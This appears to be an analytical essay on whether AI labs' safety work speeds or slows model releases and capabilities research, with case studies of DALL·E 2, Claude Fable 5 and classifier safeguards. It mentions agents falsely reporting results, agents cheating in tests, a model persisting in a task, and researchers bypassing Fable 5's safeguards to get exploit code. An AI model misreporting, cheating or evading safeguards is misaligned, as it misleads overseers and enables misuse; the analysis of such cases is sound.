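Better agents widen the gap, and giving the safety team more chips does little to close it, because nearly all the remaining time goes to work that only people can do. A shortage of skilled people still limits that work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so safety and capabilities research may increasingly compete for reviewers.

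The shares in that calculation are invented, and not all capabilities research is easy to check. METR (2026) warns that agents may solve textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading labs use. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves its models. Some safety work is also very easy to check, such as whether an attack on a safeguard classifier gets a dangerous answer or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. Agents will probably speed up this kind of safety work as much as they speed up capabilities research, but they will probably speed up research into models' hidden motives less.

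Mistakes also do more harm in safety research. If an agent falsely reports that it has made training faster, the next run will probably expose the error. If it falsely reports that a model has no hidden goals, the lab may release the model. Safety teams will therefore want people or other models to check more of their agents' work, which uses up some of the time and compute that the agents saved.

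A lab could offset some of this by deciding who uses the agents first, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does for safety researchers. It could also measure the difference directly. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes shadow evaluation, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of compute and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers then judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. A lab could do the same with ten of its own unpublished safety projects and ten of its unpublished capabilities projects, and compare how often the agents succeeded at each.

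## Releases that safeguards allowed or held back

A lab's own researchers can start using a new model soon after training it, but the model brings in no money until customers can use it. Companies have said several times that better safeguards allowed them to release something they had held back. If they are right, even a manager who cares only about sales has a reason to give the safety team people and chips.

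### Faces and biological weapons

When OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it barred users from uploading and editing photographs of realistic faces. According to The Decoder, it feared misuse such as faked pictures of celebrities. In September it lifted the ban, saying that improvements in its safety system had made DALL·E ready for this use. It had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, tried to reduce false alarms, and built new ways to detect misuse. Later that month it also dropped the waiting list, a change that OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) again credits to better safety systems.

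By then OpenAI had a competitor in Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from August 2022. Stable Diffusion had next to no safety filters, as PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) points out. No law required OpenAI to block faces, so it could have dropped the ban at any time. The filters sped up the release only if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the ban. It had already kept the ban for about five months, which is some evidence that it would have continued. But pressure from Stable Diffusion might have ended the ban that autumn even without better filters.

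Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing to release their own. Anthropic's policy at the time required extra protections for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic decided that this model didn't yet need the extra protections, but said the next one might.

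Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with those protections, including classifiers that block dangerous questions about weapons. It hadn't established that the model was over the threshold, but could no longer rule that out. It announced no delay. Its researchers had already developed the classifiers, so the release didn't have to wait for that work.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), the company had judged the model too dangerous for general release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

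Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the main change, a new set of classifiers. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for every kind of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

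In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to work on these safeguards and doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem. So even if the safeguards sped up the release, building them competed with other projects for people.

Safeguards delayed the release by at most two months, and perhaps by less, because Anthropic changed the model as well as the classifiers. Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, about as strong or slightly stronger, at less than half the price. Anthropic was also short of chips. It included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only the first two weeks and promised to restore it when capacity allowed. Releasing the more expensive Mythos Preview in April might have reached fairly few people even if the model had been harmless.

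### What the filters cost ordinary users

Anthropic accepted cruder filters so it could release Fable 5 quickly. It set them to trigger on many requests that were probably harmless, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

An invented example shows how this kind of caution can inconvenience many harmless users. Suppose that 100 of every million sessions are dangerous. A narrow filter catches 90 of them and also flags 10,000 harmless sessions. A broader one catches 99 and flags 45,000 harmless sessions. The broader filter therefore stops nine more dangerous sessions but disrupts 35,000 more harmless ones. Sending flagged sessions to a weaker model annoys users much less than refusing to answer, and a company with more time could perhaps have caught the same nine while flagging fewer harmless sessions.

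Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for a few professions. If biologists and security researchers account for 4 percent of sessions and nearly all of those sessions go to Opus 4.8, the overall rate can still be below 5 percent, even though these customers hardly ever get the model they are paying for.

Independent testers had the same trouble. *The Batch*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now required all traffic on models of this class to be retained for 30 days.

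A lab can avoid some false alarms by making the model less dangerous. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, a later model, whose cybersecurity filter sends fewer requests to Opus 4.8 than Fable 5's does. Anthropic gave up some capability in a dangerous field and, partly as a result, customers probably got fuller use of the model's other capabilities.

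### Nineteen days off the market

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so on 12 June it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. An identity check could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, though few people would call such a check safety research.

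The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other people can check these claims.

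Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that customers got Fable 5 back the next day, at first only through platforms run by Anthropic.

If Anthropic is right about the other models, the new classifier did little to reduce the danger, since an attacker could have used one of those instead. It still helped get Fable 5 back on sale. A safeguard's effect on the release date can therefore be very different from its effect on safety.

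A common way of scoring jailbreaks might bring the two closer together. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scheme would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, and a regulator using the scheme might have asked for a fix without stopping sales.

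### Models that are still waiting

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Some launches had already been delayed. The pause will last until the classifiers improve.

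This is separate from the delayed training run, which is for a model that doesn't exist yet, though some news reports confused the two. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes clear that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

The pause delays a release for safety reasons, but more safety work would shorten it, because Anthropic is waiting until it has enough of that work to show. Suppose a held-back model would earn $100 million a week after the cost of serving it, and 100 extra engineers working for eight weeks could bring its release forward by one week. At the $445,000 salary mentioned earlier, they would cost about $7 million. The real cost would be higher if they left urgent work on another team, but it would have to be many times higher before moving them lost money.

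Adding more classifiers won't allow every model to be released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how the model behaved when it persisted in trying to finish a task. A filter for dangerous user requests would not have prevented that behavior.

### Who would have blocked the release

A safeguard can speed up a release only if someone would otherwise have held the model back. If nobody would have, building the safeguard first delays the release.

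| Release | How long it was held back | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Face editing in DALL·E 2, September 2022 | About five months | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No announced delay | Nobody, since the safeguards were ready |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | At most six to ten weeks, counted from Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Return of Fable 5, July 2026 | 19 days | US government |
| New Anthropic models, late 2026 | Still waiting in early December | Anthropic |

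Suppose a company finishes a model today and the safeguard for it will be ready in 60 days. If the company waits for the safeguard, it releases the model on day 60. If it doesn't build one, it releases the model immediately, unless its own doubts or a regulator delay the release by 200 days. Building the safeguard leads to an earlier release on average only if the chance of that delay is above 30 percent. If the safeguard is ready on the day the model is finished, as with Opus 4, building it leads to an earlier release on average whenever there is any chance of the delay.

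Fable 5 allows an unusually good comparison because Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, at the same price. It released Fable 5 to the general public with full safeguards, and Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic was evidently unwilling to sell Mythos 5 to everyone that day.

Even without a safeguarded release, though, Anthropic would have had customers. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms had access in June, while TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* mentions several hundred organisations. Anthropic could have kept adding vetted customers without better filters. The government also treated vetting as a substitute for filters when it cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June while Fable 5, with all its safeguards, was still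 suspended.

It is harder to know how long Anthropic would have kept waiting. A company can relax a rule it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its commitments to slow down or stop. Waiting two more months while a rival sold something similar would have been much harder than the two months it did wait. Anthropic may also have had reasons other than safety to wait. If a chip shortage would have kept Mythos Preview off the general market until June anyway, the safeguards saved less time than the dates suggest.

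The government's role in releases changed during 2026. The day after Fable 5's launch, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order to make testing for certain dangers mandatory, so presumably it wasn't mandatory when Anthropic launched the model. Two days later, with no testing law that allowed it to restrict the model, the government used export controls instead. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After that, any American lab planning to release a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards had to consider that the government might stop it.

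A rule can also be so strict that safeguards don't help a lab release its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that if the government consistently recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If regulators demanded perfect resistance, better classifiers wouldn't make any release happen sooner. Safety work speeds up releases most when a regulator sets a demanding but achievable standard and the lab knows it in advance.

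Amodei's November proposals would create a standard of roughly this kind. Johnson reports that he is open to limits on compute for AI research but is more enthusiastic about blocking dangerous models until their safeguards catch up, because that gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block releases, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls when these risks are so hard to measure. An unpredictable regulator gives a lab reason to build more safeguards than it needs, or to spend the money on lobbying instead.

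### Whether customers would insist on it

Business customers could enforce their own rule by refusing to buy unsafe models. There is little published evidence that they would, and most of it comes from sellers.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that job candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice make other companies more interested in that practice, and that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". He gives no figures. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, which will build products with Claude for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. A bank probably cares whether its supplier takes safety seriously, but it also cares about price and model quality, and a partnership announcement doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

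The two versions of the June model cost the same, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The equal prices don't show what safety is worth, because customers couldn't choose between the versions. If Anthropic had let anyone buy either one, many programmers would probably have picked the one with fewer interruptions.

The clearest evidence on customers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and that the 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Both measures mostly protect people other than the customer. A company that buys Fable 5 to write software gains almost nothing when a classifier stops a stranger from designing a virus, but it suffers when the classifier wrongly flags the company's own work as an attack.

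Customers have much more reason to pay for safety that protects them than for safety that protects other people. An agent that cheats, as some did in Gray Swan's tests, is a nuisance for the customer using it. Customer demand may therefore be enough to get companies to train agents not to cheat, while protection against biological weapons probably needs a company policy or a law.

Customers also want a model that stays available. Rojas notes that Anthropic's business customers rely on predictable release schedules to plan their software. In June they lost a new model without warning, and some may now prefer a supplier whose safeguards satisfy the government, even if they don't care about the safeguards themselves. The lab would then have a commercial reason to meet the regulator's demand.

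Anthropic could learn what retention costs by offering customers a discount for accepting it and seeing how large the discount has to be. It could also check whether customers whose work triggers many false alarms spend less the following quarter than similar customers whose work triggers few.

The distillation classifier is a special case because Anthropic would want it even if no rule or customer required it. It makes Claude harder for competitors to copy. Anthropic says it worries that copies could spread without safeguards, but the classifier also protects its commercial lead. If it works, it slows capabilities progress at rival labs without slowing Anthropic's own.

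### From earlier sales to faster research

Selling a model in June instead of August doesn't make it more capable. Anthropic's researchers also didn't have to wait for the public release to use models of this class. In March, before Mythos Preview reached its first outside partners, staff were already estimating how much more they produced with it. Anthropic also promises not to train new models on the traffic it keeps for 30 days, so that data can't improve the next model either.

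An earlier release can help capabilities research by bringing in revenue. The company spends some of the profit on chips, and researchers get part of the new compute. In the invented example, if safeguards bring a release forward by eight weeks and each week earns $100 million after costs, the company gains $800 million. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute at its third-quarter rate, so $800 million would buy about 2 percent more. If the company divided the added compute as usual, the Greenblatt formula used earlier implies that software progress would be about 0.9 percent faster, a gain of roughly three days over a year.

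Even that gain comes late, because Anthropic commits to most of its compute years ahead, while the new customers need chips immediately. If serving them cuts R&D's share of the company's compute from 70 to 65 percent for those eight weeks, research loses nearly two days. The early release would still produce a net gain, but only of a day or two. Anthropic's rationing of Fable 5 suggests that compute was in fact short, though the company may have protected its researchers' share and let its subscribers wait.

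A lab can also raise money from investors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion. That would pay for about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, so eight weeks' profit from one model is small by comparison. But investors paid those prices because they expect Anthropic to keep selling new models. A safeguard that convinces them future releases won't be held back could help research far more than the sales it brings forward, though nobody has measured that effect.

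Safeguards on a lab's internal use of a model affect research much more directly. Johnson reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. During that time, its researchers had only limited use of a tool that might have sped up their work. Finishing the monitoring a week sooner would have given them full use of the model a week sooner, without the lab having to earn money first. A safety team that wants to show it helps capabilities research would therefore have a better case with its internal monitors than with its misuse filters.
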